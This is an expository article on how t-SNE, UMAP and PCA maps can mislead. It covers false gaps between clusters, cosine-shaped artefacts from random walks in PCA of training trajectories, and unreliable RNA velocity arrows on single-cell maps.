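A map can also mislead about points that lie between groups. To study this, Liu and colleagues treat the placing of a new vector x on a frozen t-SNE or UMAP layout as a function, which they call the leave-one-out map:

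f(x) = the y that minimises L(y; x).

For t-SNE, the loss is

L(y; x) = −2 Σᵢ vᵢ log w(yᵢ, y) + log Z(y),

where vᵢ is the similarity between x and the i-th original vector, w is the similarity of two dots on the map, and Z adds up the similarities of all the dots, including the new one.

The function f is useful because we can test whether it is continuous. For PCA, f is continuous, so a small change in a vector always makes a small change in its position on the map. For t-SNE and UMAP, f has jumps, which Liu and colleagues divide into two kinds.

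An *overconfidence-inducing* discontinuity lies between two groups. The sudden jump of a dot as its vector moved steadily from one group to the other is an example. To explain it, Liu and colleagues analyse two clusters that are far apart on the map, with centres at θ and −θ. Near the midpoint, the force on a new dot at y is approximately

(y∥ − y⊥ + εθ) / ‖θ‖².

Here y∥ is the part of y along the line through the two centres, y⊥ is the part at right angles to it, and ε is positive if the new vector is slightly more similar to the cluster at θ. The term −y⊥ pulls the dot towards the line, and y∥ pushes it along the line, away from the midpoint. The dot cannot stay between the clusters, so even a tiny value of ε can determine which one it joins. Vectors that belong partly to both groups therefore look like clear members of one, and the map shows a gap between the clusters.

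A *fracture-inducing* discontinuity is more local and usually results from setting the perplexity too low. The loss then has many local minima, where dots get stuck and form small clumps in arbitrary places, even when the data contain no clusters.

Both kinds appeared in a t-SNE map of 500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped groups. These points were already two-dimensional, so plotting them directly would have given an accurate map. A lack of space on the page therefore cannot explain all false gaps. Some result from what t-SNE is designed to preserve.

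Liu and colleagues base two diagnostic scores on the leave-one-out map, and neither needs class labels:

- The perturbation score looks for jumps between groups. It moves one original vector by a fixed length λ, in both directions along each of the first three principal components, and records the largest resulting movement of its dot.
- The singularity score looks for fractures. It is 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the dot. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a tiny change in the vector can move the dot a long way, and the score is high.

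In one test, t-SNE broke a Swiss roll of 1,000 points into two pieces, and the points with high perturbation scores lay along the break. Two earlier diagnostics, EMBEDR and scDEED, marked most of the points as unreliable, so they did not locate the break.

In another test, Liu and colleagues took a standard version of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, already trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They gave it photographs from the same collection and pictures of textures, which belong to none of the classes. On the t-SNE map of the resulting vectors, some textures appeared inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and cars. In the original space, the vectors for these textures resembled those of both the photographs and the other textures.

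They then checked whether perturbation scores could pick out the textures in three selected clusters. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen texture has a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The average area was 0.75 for perturbation scores, compared with 0.70 for kernel PCA and 0.41 for a one-class support vector machine, two established methods of detecting unusual data. The scores also correlated with the network's own uncertainty about each image, at 0.49 to 0.64. This is evidence that some of the false confidence on a map of representations can be detected, but an area of 0.75 still means many mistakes, and the advantage over kernel PCA is small.

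Liu and colleagues choose a perplexity by averaging the top 5 per cent of singularity scores at each setting. The average falls quickly as perplexity rises and then levels off, and they recommend a value near that bend. For 421 mouse stem cells, this gave a perplexity of 25 and a neighbourhood score of 0.56, compared with 0.50 at the perplexity of 3 chosen with scDEED. A third diagnostic, DynamicViz, gave a perplexity of 20 and a score of 0.55. On simulated data, tuning perplexity this way also improved several measures of cluster quality. This is weaker support because those measures are higher when clusters on the map are compact and well separated, and t-SNE can exaggerate both properties.

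The perturbation score is also slow to compute. The exact version took about 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or roughly two days for 5,000 images. Approximating the score and preselecting likely points reduced the average to 0.47 seconds per point, or about 40 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues warn that the scores may miss distortions with other causes, such as poor starting positions.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

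Biologists have debated most openly whether such maps are worth making. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argues that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. Chari and Pachter examined how biologists use maps of single cells and concluded that extensive distortions and inconsistent practices make the maps counterproductive for exploring data. They favour testing a specific hypothesis, using reductions designed for that question and studying the relevant features directly.

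Chari and Pachter likened t-SNE and UMAP maps to an arbitrary shape, an elephant. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the comparison relied on inadequate measures of quality. They measured how well the maps preserve neighbourhoods and classes, and report that by those standards t-SNE and UMAP carry relevant biological information. They concede that the maps do not preserve distances in the original space.

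If an elephant-shaped map and a t-SNE map receive similar scores, either the t-SNE map is as arbitrary as the elephant or the score does not detect what the t-SNE map preserves. For example, suppose three cell types are far apart, and a map keeps each type together but places the three at the wrong distances. The distances between types are useless, but a biologist can still use the map to find cells of the same type. An elephant-shaped map that scattered each type across its body would be useless for both purposes. Lause and colleagues have the better argument on this narrower point, because a comparison with an arbitrary shape means little unless the score can detect the structure in question.

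Class preservation is a convincing measure only if evidence other than the map and the vectors behind it supports the classes. For example, if the cell types came from clustering the same gene measurements, a map that keeps cells of the same type together reproduces that clustering but does not confirm that the types are biologically real.

Chari and Pachter's claim that distortion is inevitable has some theoretical support. Bergam and colleagues cite a related proof (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2026) that any method that maps data into a small, fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all possible data sets. But real data sets are not drawn at random from all possible ones, and they often have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates. How much of the neighbourhood structure a map preserves therefore has to be checked for each data set.

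The two sides agree that distances on these maps are unreliable, but disagree about whether neighbourhoods and classes are enough to make a map a good starting point for research. The answer depends on how often the ideas that biologists get from maps hold up in later experiments, compared with ideas from the targeted analyses that Chari and Pachter prefer, so quality scores alone cannot settle the question. The methods were still disputed in March 2026, when *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* described them as both central to modern biology and controversial. The faults it lists include exaggerated differences between clusters, lost variation in density and trajectories that do not exist.

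### Why people still misread the gaps

People still read too much into these maps despite published warnings. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, selected from 312. They counted a method as misused when the task depended on structure the method does not aim to preserve, such as using t-SNE to judge the distance between clusters. t-SNE accounted for the most cases, while UMAP had the highest rate of misuse relative to its popularity. The pattern persisted in papers published after well-known guides to both methods. About 44 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

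About half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling also counted as misuse, so the problem is not confined to t-SNE and UMAP. The review judged whether each paper's method suited its task, not whether its conclusions were wrong, so its figures measure the risk of error rather than actual errors. The figures also do not apply to science as a whole. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. It also found that they use maps both to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations.

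To find out why misuse happens, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of these methods. Four knew of no methods other than t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell the three apart. Others described social pressure. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations, and three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticize a less familiar method. Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested the same three methods.

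Eight of the 12 volunteers had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated classes or clusters. This is particularly harmful for claims about gaps, because t-SNE can already make weak separation look strong, and choosing the clearest of many maps favours the one that exaggerates it most. Twelve volunteers cannot show how common this habit is, but a reader who sees only the final map cannot know how many others the researcher rejected.

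Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists in dimensionality reduction. Five blamed convenient software, because t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained libraries while many alternatives are hard to find or run. Two suggested that people naturally prefer well-separated clusters. Two said another obstacle is that novices find the existing survey papers difficult to understand.

An early version of the review proposed, with some reluctance, that software should choose the method and settings. The final version instead recommends automating the repetitive work and leaving the final decision to the analyst. Full automation would also require a quality score to optimise, and Machado and colleagues showed with their deliberately bad maps that a layout can score well and still be wrong.

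## What does a smooth curve on a map show?

When researchers apply PCA to a long trajectory, the map can show a smooth arc. The dots cross steadily from one side to the other along the first axis, while along the second they move one way, turn and come back. A random walk, in which every step is independent of the earlier ones and has no preferred direction, produces the same arc, so the arc alone doesn't show that the system followed a simple course and changed direction halfway. The random walk is therefore a natural null model for trajectory maps.

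### A walk along the edges of a cube

Three steps are enough to show the effect. Start at one corner of a cube and walk along three edges, each in a new direction. PCA gives these positions:

| Corner of the cube | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Each step of the walk was at right angles to the others and took the walk farther from its starting point. The map keeps 88 per cent of the variance, yet it shows a symmetrical U, as if the walk had turned back.

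A random walk in a space of many dimensions is a longer version of this, because random directions there are almost at right angles.

### Why the components are cosines

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the map of a long random walk. The walk follows the rule

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ,

where ξₜ is a random step with an average of zero. If there are many more dimensions than steps, and the randomness is spread over enough of them, all the steps have nearly the same length, which we can take as 1, and are nearly at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem,

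‖xₛ − xₜ‖² = |s − t|.

The squared distance between two points is therefore the number of steps between them. Apart from rotations and reflections, a PCA map depends only on the distances between points, so all such walks of the same length produce the same map.

Let uₜ be the value of one component at time t. For these distances, the PCA equation reduces to

−uₜ₋₁ + 2uₜ − uₜ₊₁ = uₜ / λ,

where λ is proportional to the variance along that component. A cosine solves this equation, because cos(θ(t − 1)) + cos(θ(t + 1)) = 2 cos θ cos θt. Substituting it gives 1/λ = 2(1 − cos θ). The curve must also be flat at both ends of the recording, which for n points allows only θ = πk/n, with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a long walk, the k-th component is therefore proportional to cos(πkt/n), and

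λₖ = 1 / (2(1 − cos(πk/n))) ≈ n² / (π²k²).

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the share of the variance along component k is

6 / (π²k²).

The first component accounts for 61 per cent of the variance and the second for 15 per cent, a total of 76 per cent, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to about 80. The first twelve components account for about 95 per cent and the first 66 for about 99 per cent.

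This formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, so even a random walk through a million dimensions would have 76 per cent of its variance in its first two principal components. A high explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a trajectory is low-dimensional. Li and colleagues noted that most of the variance in their training paths lay in the first two components, as it would for a random walk.

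The positions on the map are

y₁ = a cos(πt/n) and y₂ = (a/2) cos(2πt/n), with a = √(2n)/π.

Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, these combine to give

y₂ = y₁²/a − a/2,

which is a parabola. Other pairs of components trace other Lissajous curves, the figures drawn by a point that moves as a wave in both directions at once. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the first five components matched the predicted cosines almost exactly. In 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but had the same shapes, even when the random steps were larger in some directions than in others.

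t-SNE and UMAP also tend to draw a random walk as a thread. The nearest neighbours of each point are the points just before and after it, so the neighbour graph is a chain in order of time. UMAP's spectral start turns such a chain into nearly the same cosines.

### Why a jagged walk looks smooth

PCA builds its axes from the steps of the walk itself. For a long walk, the first axis is

v₁ = √(2/n) Σⱼ sin(πj/n) ξⱼ.

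All the weights in this sum are positive. Because the steps are at right angles, step j moves the dot along the first axis by √(2/n) sin(πj/n), so every step moves it forward. The second axis has weights of sin(2πj/n), which are positive in the first half of the recording and negative in the second half, so the dot moves one way along it until the midpoint and then returns.

After the walk is over, PCA searches a very large number of directions and keeps those in which the walk happened to make the steadiest progress. The jagged part of the movement is in the directions that PCA drops. In a walk of 1,000 steps, each step is 1 unit long in the original space but moves the dot by at most about 0.06 units on the map.

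### The turn depends on the recording

The second component turns at the midpoint of the recording, wherever that is. If the researcher records the same walk for twice as long, the turn comes twice as late. The table shows the second component as a fraction of its largest value:

| Step | Recording of 1,000 steps | Recording of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
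| 500 | −1.00 (turn) | 0.00 |
| 750 | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | −1.00 (turn) |
| 1,500 | | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | | 1.00 |

Step 500 looks like a turning point in the shorter recording and an ordinary moment in the longer one, although both recordings are of the same walk.

Extending the curve doesn't predict where the walk will go either. New steps are nearly at right angles to all the earlier ones, and so to the map's axes, which are sums of earlier steps. If the researcher keeps the axes from the first 1,000 steps, the dot almost stops moving at step 1,000, even though the walk is about 32 units away after another 1,000 steps. If the researcher recalculates the axes using all 2,000 steps, step 1,000 becomes the turning point of the new curve.

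The dot seems to slow down toward the end of the recording. The first component covers about 16 per cent of its range in the middle tenth of the recording but only 2.4 per cent in the last tenth. A reader could easily mistake this for a system settling into a final state.

Lorch asks whether the axes settle early enough for the steady rise of the first component to be useful for forecasting. In a random walk, the first component also moves steadily in one direction, but the axes never settle.

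They can settle if the system has a real drift, meaning that each step also includes a small constant movement in one direction. With random steps of length 1 and a drift of 0.1 per step, the drift carries the system 100 units in 1,000 steps, while the random part carries it about 32. The first component then mostly follows the drift, so a researcher can estimate the drift's direction from the first half of the recording and make useful predictions about the second half. The turn in the second component is still an artefact. The drift is antisymmetric about the midpoint and cos(2πt/n) is symmetric, so the drift doesn't change that component, which still turns halfway through.

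A smooth arc also does not show whether the system is free to wander off. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a random walk with a pull towards a fixed point, known as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

In many dimensions, a walk that starts at the fixed point moves away until it is about 1/√(α(2 − α)) from it, then stays near that distance, wandering around a sphere. For α = 0.0001, the distance is about 71 units, and the walk takes roughly 5,000 steps to reach it. Its first 1,000 steps look almost identical to those of a free random walk, even though the long-term behaviour is very different. With α = 0.1, the familiar curves were unrecognisable after 1,000 steps.

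### Training runs and other smooth series

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with two image classifiers. One was a linear model trained for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The other was ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They recorded the parameters every 100 steps throughout training, and at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end. ResNet-50 had too many parameters for direct PCA, so they first randomly projected its parameters into 30,000 dimensions.

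The variances for the linear model resembled those of a walk with a pull towards a fixed point. The variances for ResNet-50 resembled those of a random walk with a strong drift. In the middle of training, ResNet-50's paths looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. Drift would have this effect, because it stretches the ends of the path along the first axis. Later in training, the paths looked less like those of a random walk.

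These results show that a PCA map can look much the same whether or not the system is learning anything. ResNet-50 did learn, reaching 71 per cent accuracy. The comparison dates from 2018 and covers two image models, so it cannot establish how closely the training of a modern language model resembles a random walk.

Shinn extended the analysis beyond random walks in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). According to *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), Shinn's work shows that other series in which nearby moments are similar can produce distorted versions of the same waves. One reason is that if the similarity between two moments depends only on the time between them, no moment stands out as a place for a component to peak. The components of a long recording are then close to regular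 waves, even if nothing in the system oscillates.

In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) conclude more generally that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical features, which need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

Small differences in timing can have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) gives an example in which many neurons have the same brief response z(t), but each has its own small delay or advance τᵢ. The response of neuron i, with strength aᵢ, is approximately

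aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t).

With no time shifts, one component would describe all the neurons. The shifts add a second component that resembles z′, the rate of change of the response z, and a third that resembles the rate of change of z′. If z rises and falls once, z′ is first positive and then negative, so plotting z against z′ gives a loop. Each neuron's activity only rose and fell, but a reader might infer from the loop that the system went through a cycle. The coordinates of a hidden state could produce the same loop if they all made one change at slightly different times.

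### When another measurement supports a turn

A turn on a PCA map can still be real. If a system moves in one direction for 500 steps and then in another for 1,500, the corner stays at step 500 in any recording that includes both parts. An artificial turn moves when the recording is shortened or extended, so repeating the analysis on shorter and longer sections of a trajectory can help to separate a real change from an artefact.

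For a different check, Carroll and colleagues trained 24 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to solve regression problems from examples in the input. Each problem contained up to 16 pairs of x and y related by a hidden rule, and the network predicted each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The training data contained between 1 and 32,768 different rules, depending on the network, and one further network received a new rule every time.

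A network can solve this task in two ways. It can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule, or it can memorise the training rules and work out which one fits the examples. Memorising is more accurate for the training rules but worse for others.

Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions on the same 512 sequences, giving 8,192 numbers per checkpoint, and ran a single PCA on the checkpoints of all 24 networks. The paths of networks trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation. With very few rules, the path went directly to memorisation, and with 362 or more, it went to ridge regression and stayed there.

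They warn that turning points in a map of this kind need not be meaningful, citing the results for random walks. They accept this turning point only because it agrees with the networks' errors on new rules, which fell while the path approached ridge regression and rose after it turned away. The errors are good supporting evidence because they were measured on different test sequences and calculated without PCA.

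The timing also supports their interpretation. The turns on the map coincided with the lowest error on new rules, which came at step 2,570 for the network with 16 rules and at step 14,700 for the one with 128. All the networks had the same checkpoints, so a turn caused only by the recording should have come at about the same step in each.

By contrast, Carroll and colleagues interpret the first component, which follows the loss on the sequences used for the map, as a measure of how far training has progressed. PCA of a time series usually finds such a measure first, and they do not treat it as a discovery.

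The shape of the curve also depends on which checkpoints are used. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others spaced logarithmically, which are closer together early in training. The logarithmic checkpoints alone gave similar curves, but the evenly spaced ones alone gave quite different curves. Spacing can change the curve even for a random walk. If the walk is recorded at logarithmic intervals from step 1 to step 150,000, the second component turns about a fifth of the way through instead of halfway.

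### Comparison with a matched random walk

The formula for an ideal random walk assumes a long recording and steps of similar size. For real data, a better null model is a random walk with the same number of steps and the same step lengths as the recorded trajectory. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Progressive Cramming* for a task in which a single vector stores a text.

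In one experiment, researchers kept a language model's parameters fixed and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced the first token of a text. They then adjusted that vector further until the model reproduced the first two tokens, then three, and so on until the procedure failed. The successive vectors form a trajectory. For Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, but about 83 principal components accounted for 99 per cent of the variance along a trajectory.

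To find out how surprising this was, Tarasov and colleagues took the step lengths of each real path, shuffled them and gave each step a random direction. They then counted how many components the random path needed to reach 99 per cent:

| Model | Average number of stages | Components, real path | Components, random walk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 | 0.84 |
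| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 | 1.61 |

For the three smaller models, the real paths needed only slightly fewer components than the random ones. Tarasov and colleagues concede that a random walk with a little extra smoothness could explain much of this low dimensionality. For Llama, the real paths needed about 1.6 times as many components as the random ones, so they were more spread out than a random walk. Without the null model, 83 components out of a possible 4,096 would look like strong evidence of a simple path.

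Model size may not be the only reason for this reversal. When Tarasov and colleagues raised the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) for SmolLM2-1.7B from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 1.0, the number of components rose from 33 to 72 and then 100. A long random walk with equal steps needs about 60 to 66. The number of components therefore depends on how the program searches as well as on the model.

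For a second null model, Tarasov and colleagues kept the real steps but shuffled their order, then checked whether long steps tended to follow long ones and short steps short ones. In the two smallest models, the correlation between the lengths of consecutive steps was close to zero, as in the shuffled paths. It was 0.11 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.44 for Llama. They interpret the positive correlations as a path that stays in one region for a while and then jumps to another.

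The steps also varied widely in length. The longest was typically 7 to 22 times the median, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 times for a smooth curve. Tarasov and colleagues treat the number of components only as supporting evidence for separate regions. Neither null model tests whether anyone could predict the next jump.

### Do different networks follow the same path?

There is evidence that training paths have more in common with one another than random walks do. Mao and colleagues argued in *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold* (2024) that different networks follow a shared path in prediction space. A point in this space records a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so researchers can directly compare networks with different parameters.

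Random walks could explain why separate maps of different networks look alike, because PCA turns every long random walk into the same parabola, but they could not easily explain why the networks follow the same path on one map with shared axes. Independent walks in a space of many dimensions move in different directions, so each needs its own axes. If 24 walks started at the same point and wandered equally far, the first two components of a joint PCA would capture only about 7 per cent of the variance.

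In the joint PCA by Carroll and colleagues, the first two components explained 27.5 per cent of the variance. This suggests that the 24 networks shared more than a starting point, but the comparison with unrelated walks is approximate. The networks' predictions may vary in far fewer than 8,192 independent directions, which would make such walks overlap more.

A shared task can also make paths look alike. An untrained classifier typically gives every class a similar probability, and a well-trained one gives most of the probability to the correct class. In prediction space, many networks therefore start near one point and finish near another, whatever path they take in between. A fairer null model would use random walks that share fixed start and end points. Halfway through, two such independent walks are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the straight line between those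 points. Networks that follow the same curved path should instead be closer to one another than to that line.

Paths can also coincide in prediction space while diverging in another space. Tarasov and colleagues started from the same vector with different learning rates and reached several vectors that reproduced the same text perfectly. These vectors were about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from one another as from their common starting point and lay in largely different directions. They would be close together in prediction space because they all make the model produce the same tokens.

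If networks followed a shared path, completed runs could be used to forecast where a new one was likely to go. However, the networks that Carroll and colleagues trained started with the same parameters and still ended in different places, depending on the number of rules in their training data. To test the idea, a researcher could leave out one network, build the map from the others, and use the missing network's early checkpoints to forecast its later predictions. The forecast would need to beat the usual baselines and also the guess that the network moves straight towards the correct answers.

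## Do arrows and paths on a map show where a system goes next?

An arrow on a map shows one direction of travel from one point. It can be right for every system plotted at that point only if they all move to the same next point. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP don't ensure this, because they don't use information about which state follows which.

### When a map can have its own dynamics

Let F be the rule that turns a system's state x into its next state, and let m(x) be the position of x on the map. The map has its own dynamics if, for any two states x and x′,

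m(x) = m(x′) implies m(F(x)) = m(F(x′)).

Let F(x) be the state that follows x, and m(x) the place of x on the map. If states that share a place always move to the same next place, a rule G can give the next place from the current one alone, with m(F(x)) = G(m(x)). A reader could then follow arrows from place to place without the original vectors. If the system involves chance, as a language model does when it samples words, states that share a place must have the same probabilities of moving to each next place.

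A system with three numbers is enough to break the condition. At every step, the first number rises by 1 and the third stays the same. Once the first number has reached 3, each step also adds ten times the third number to the second. Two systems start at (0, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, −0.1), and the map shows only the first two numbers:

| Step | System A | Dot for A | System B | Dot for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
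| 2 | (2, 0, 0.1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0, −0.1) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 0, 0.1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0, −0.1) | (3, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 1, 0.1) | (4, 1) | (4, −1, −0.1) | (4, −1) |
| 5 | (5, 2, 0.1) | (5, 2) | (5, −2, −0.1) | (5, −2) |

At (3, 0), system A turns left and system B turns right. The average of their moves is an arrow pointing straight ahead, which neither system follows. More recordings would make this average more precise, but it still wouldn't show where either system goes next. The earlier dots don't help either, because both systems reached (3, 0) by the same route. After one more step, the last two dots do help, because they show which way the system turned.

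A map can have this problem even when it keeps nearly all the variance. A PCA map of steps 0 to 6 of both systems keeps 99.9 per cent of the variance, yet it places the two dots at the fork less than 0.01 units apart. A direction with very little variation can still determine where a system goes next. For a PCA map and a linear rule, F(x) = Ax, a state's position on the map determines its next position exactly when any difference between two states that lies wholly in the dropped directions stays in those directions after the next step.

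Two states rarely fall on exactly the same spot on a real map, so forecasting from the map depends on whether neighbouring dots make similar moves. Anyone with recorded trajectories can check this by comparing how similar the next moves are among neighbours on the map and among neighbours in the original space. If the moves agree much better in the original space, the map has lost information needed to predict the next move.

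In *A Dynamical Microscope for Multivariate Oscillatory Signals*, Furman, Minati and Duch (2026) show that different kinds of movement can share a region of a map. They simulated 30 connected oscillators, switching between four patterns of connection every 10 seconds. A neural network compressed the signals to 32 numbers, and UMAP reduced these to two. The four patterns clustered somewhat on the map but overlapped too much to identify by position alone. The pattern of connection still accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in average speed, measured using all 32 numbers. To draw arrows, they divided the map into a 15 × 15 grid and averaged the movements in each square. A single arrow may therefore blend up to four kinds of movement where the patterns overlap. Furman and colleagues did not measure how often the directions in a square conflicted.

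### How RNA velocity puts arrows on a map

Biologists have long drawn arrows on maps of single cells. Sequencing destroys a cell, so each cell provides one snapshot and no trajectory. Biologists use a method called RNA velocity to estimate from that snapshot how the cell was changing.

When a cell uses a gene, it first makes a raw, "unspliced" RNA copy, then cuts out some sections to produce a finished, "spliced" copy. If a cell has an amount u of unspliced RNA and s of spliced RNA for a gene, then

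ds/dt = βu − γs,

where β is the rate of splicing and γ the rate at which finished copies break down. Suppose that β = 1, γ = 0.5 and s = 6. If u = 4, the spliced amount is rising at a rate of 1, and if u = 2, it is falling at a rate of 1. A cell's velocity is the list of these rates for all the genes that fit the model well enough.

This method uses unspliced counts as well as spliced ones. Biologists usually make the map from spliced counts alone, so two cells with the same spliced counts appear in the same place even if they are changing in opposite directions. The unspliced counts can in principle distinguish them. But these counts are low and noisy, so the software first replaces each cell's counts with an average over its nearest neighbours, which it finds using the spliced counts. If neighbouring cells are changing in different directions, the averaging blurs the difference that the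 unspliced counts should show.

The velocities have as many dimensions as there are genes, so the software must also convert them into arrows on the page. On a PCA map, the arrow for a velocity v is simply (u₁ᵀv, u₂ᵀv), but UMAP and t-SNE have no such formula. Zheng, Stein-O’Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Pumping the brakes on RNA velocity*, analyse the usual solution, which is to make each arrow a weighted average of the displacements from the cell to other cells on the map:

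arrow of cell i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (yⱼ − yᵢ).

The weight wᵢⱼ is large if the direction from cell i to cell j in the original space has a high cosine similarity to cell i's velocity. In scVelo, a widely used program, the sum includes only the cell's neighbours and their neighbours. The program then usually averages the arrows over small areas of the map, rescales their lengths and often joins them into smooth streamlines.

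The cosine ignores length, so multiplying a cell's velocity by ten leaves its weights and its arrow unchanged. The arrow's length depends on how far away the neighbours are on the map and how well their directions agree, so it cannot show how fast the cell is changing.

Arrows can also point only towards sampled cells. Suppose a cell at (0, 0) on the map has two neighbours, one at (2, 1) with a weight of 0.9 and one at (2, −1) with a weight of 0.1. The arrow is (2, 0.8), pointing up and to the right. If the first neighbour were missing from the sample, the second would receive all the weight and the arrow would be (2, −1), pointing down and to the right, even though the cell's own velocity would be the same.

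### Testing the arrows

Zheng and colleagues did this experiment with real cells from a developing mouse pancreas. On the full map, arrows led from the precursors of hormone-producing cells towards beta cells, as biologists expected. The researchers then removed the beta cells and recalculated the arrows, using the velocities they had already estimated from the full data. The precursors' arrows now pointed towards alpha cells, a different type. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the method interpolates between observed states more than it extrapolates to future ones. This seriously limits forecasting, because when a system is heading for a state that isn't in the data, its arrow will point towards one that is.

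A test of the arrows' accuracy used a simulation of 500 cells with 10 genes, in which the true velocities were known. With little noise, the true velocities were drawn on a PCA map both as weighted averages and by direct projection. The directions agreed closely, with a median cosine of 0.984. The length of the projected arrows had a correlation of 0.9 with the true speed in the original space, but the length of the weighted-average arrows had no meaningful relationship with it.

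With five times as much noise, the PCA map changed from a curve into a round cloud, with cells from different stages of the process close together. When applied to the estimated velocities, the weighted-average method produced a smooth flow across the cloud, but more than half the arrows differed strongly from the projections of the true velocities. Projecting the estimated velocities with PCA instead made the cells wrongly appear to flow from the edge to the centre.

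The noise had damaged the nearest-neighbour graph as well as the measurements. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the same noisy counts, but with the graph they had before adding the noise. The arrows became much more accurate, whichever method was used to draw them. Most of the improvement came from using the correct graph in the first step, when the software averages the counts. This is strong evidence that errors in the graph caused much of the failure in this simulation. Researchers can't make the same correction with real data, because they don't have the noise-free graph.

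The wrong arrows also looked more convincing. Neighbouring arrows pointed in similar directions and changed gradually across the map, while the true velocities looked disorderly because cells at different stages overlapped. Zheng and colleagues point to a similar case in real data, a map of about 68,000 blood cells on which the arrows form a coherent flow that contradicts the known course of development.

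Even if the velocities are accurate, the arrows depend on how the map is made. Chari and Pachter made UMAP maps of the same cells with 17 and with 50 neighbours, and t-SNE maps with perplexities of 17 and 50, then added velocity arrows to each. When the settings changed, continuous paths broke up, arrows pointed in different directions and new routes of development appeared.

RNA velocity works well in some systems. Zheng and colleagues tested it on cells going through the cell cycle, the repeated process of growth and division, using fluorescent proteins as separate evidence of each cell's stage. The arrows followed the cycle in the right direction, and so did most of the gene-level estimates from scVelo's newer model. This system is unusually favourable because the activity of its genes rises and falls in every cycle, so the data include both phases. In ten data sets, the only well-fitting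 genes that showed both phases were cell-cycle genes. Zheng and colleagues caution against expecting the same accuracy elsewhere.

Correct arrows say little about whether the velocities behind them are correct. For the same cells, an older model produced essentially the same arrows, but the two models' velocities for a gene had a median correlation of only 0.40. For a typical gene, the models gave opposite directions of change in activity in 30 per cent of cells. The averaging and the positions of the neighbours evidently determine much of the arrows' appearance.

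Arrows that follow the shape of a map do not confirm that the map is right, because the software built the arrows from positions on that map. Zheng and colleagues therefore call it circular to use the arrows as evidence for the map.

### Forks in a trajectory

Averaging over neighbours is especially risky where a path divides, because cells that have just entered different branches may still have very similar gene activity. The graph then links them even though they are heading for different fates. These links are false shortcuts, like the one between the tips of the U.

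Meng and Wang (2026), in *A statistical theory of graph regularization for RNA velocity near developmental bifurcations*, study a common form of smoothing mathematically. Given estimated velocities V⁰, it finds the velocities V that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Vᵢ − V⁰ᵢ‖² + ρ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²,

where the second sum runs over the links of the graph and ρ sets the strength of the smoothing. The first term keeps each velocity close to its estimate, and the second makes linked cells similar.

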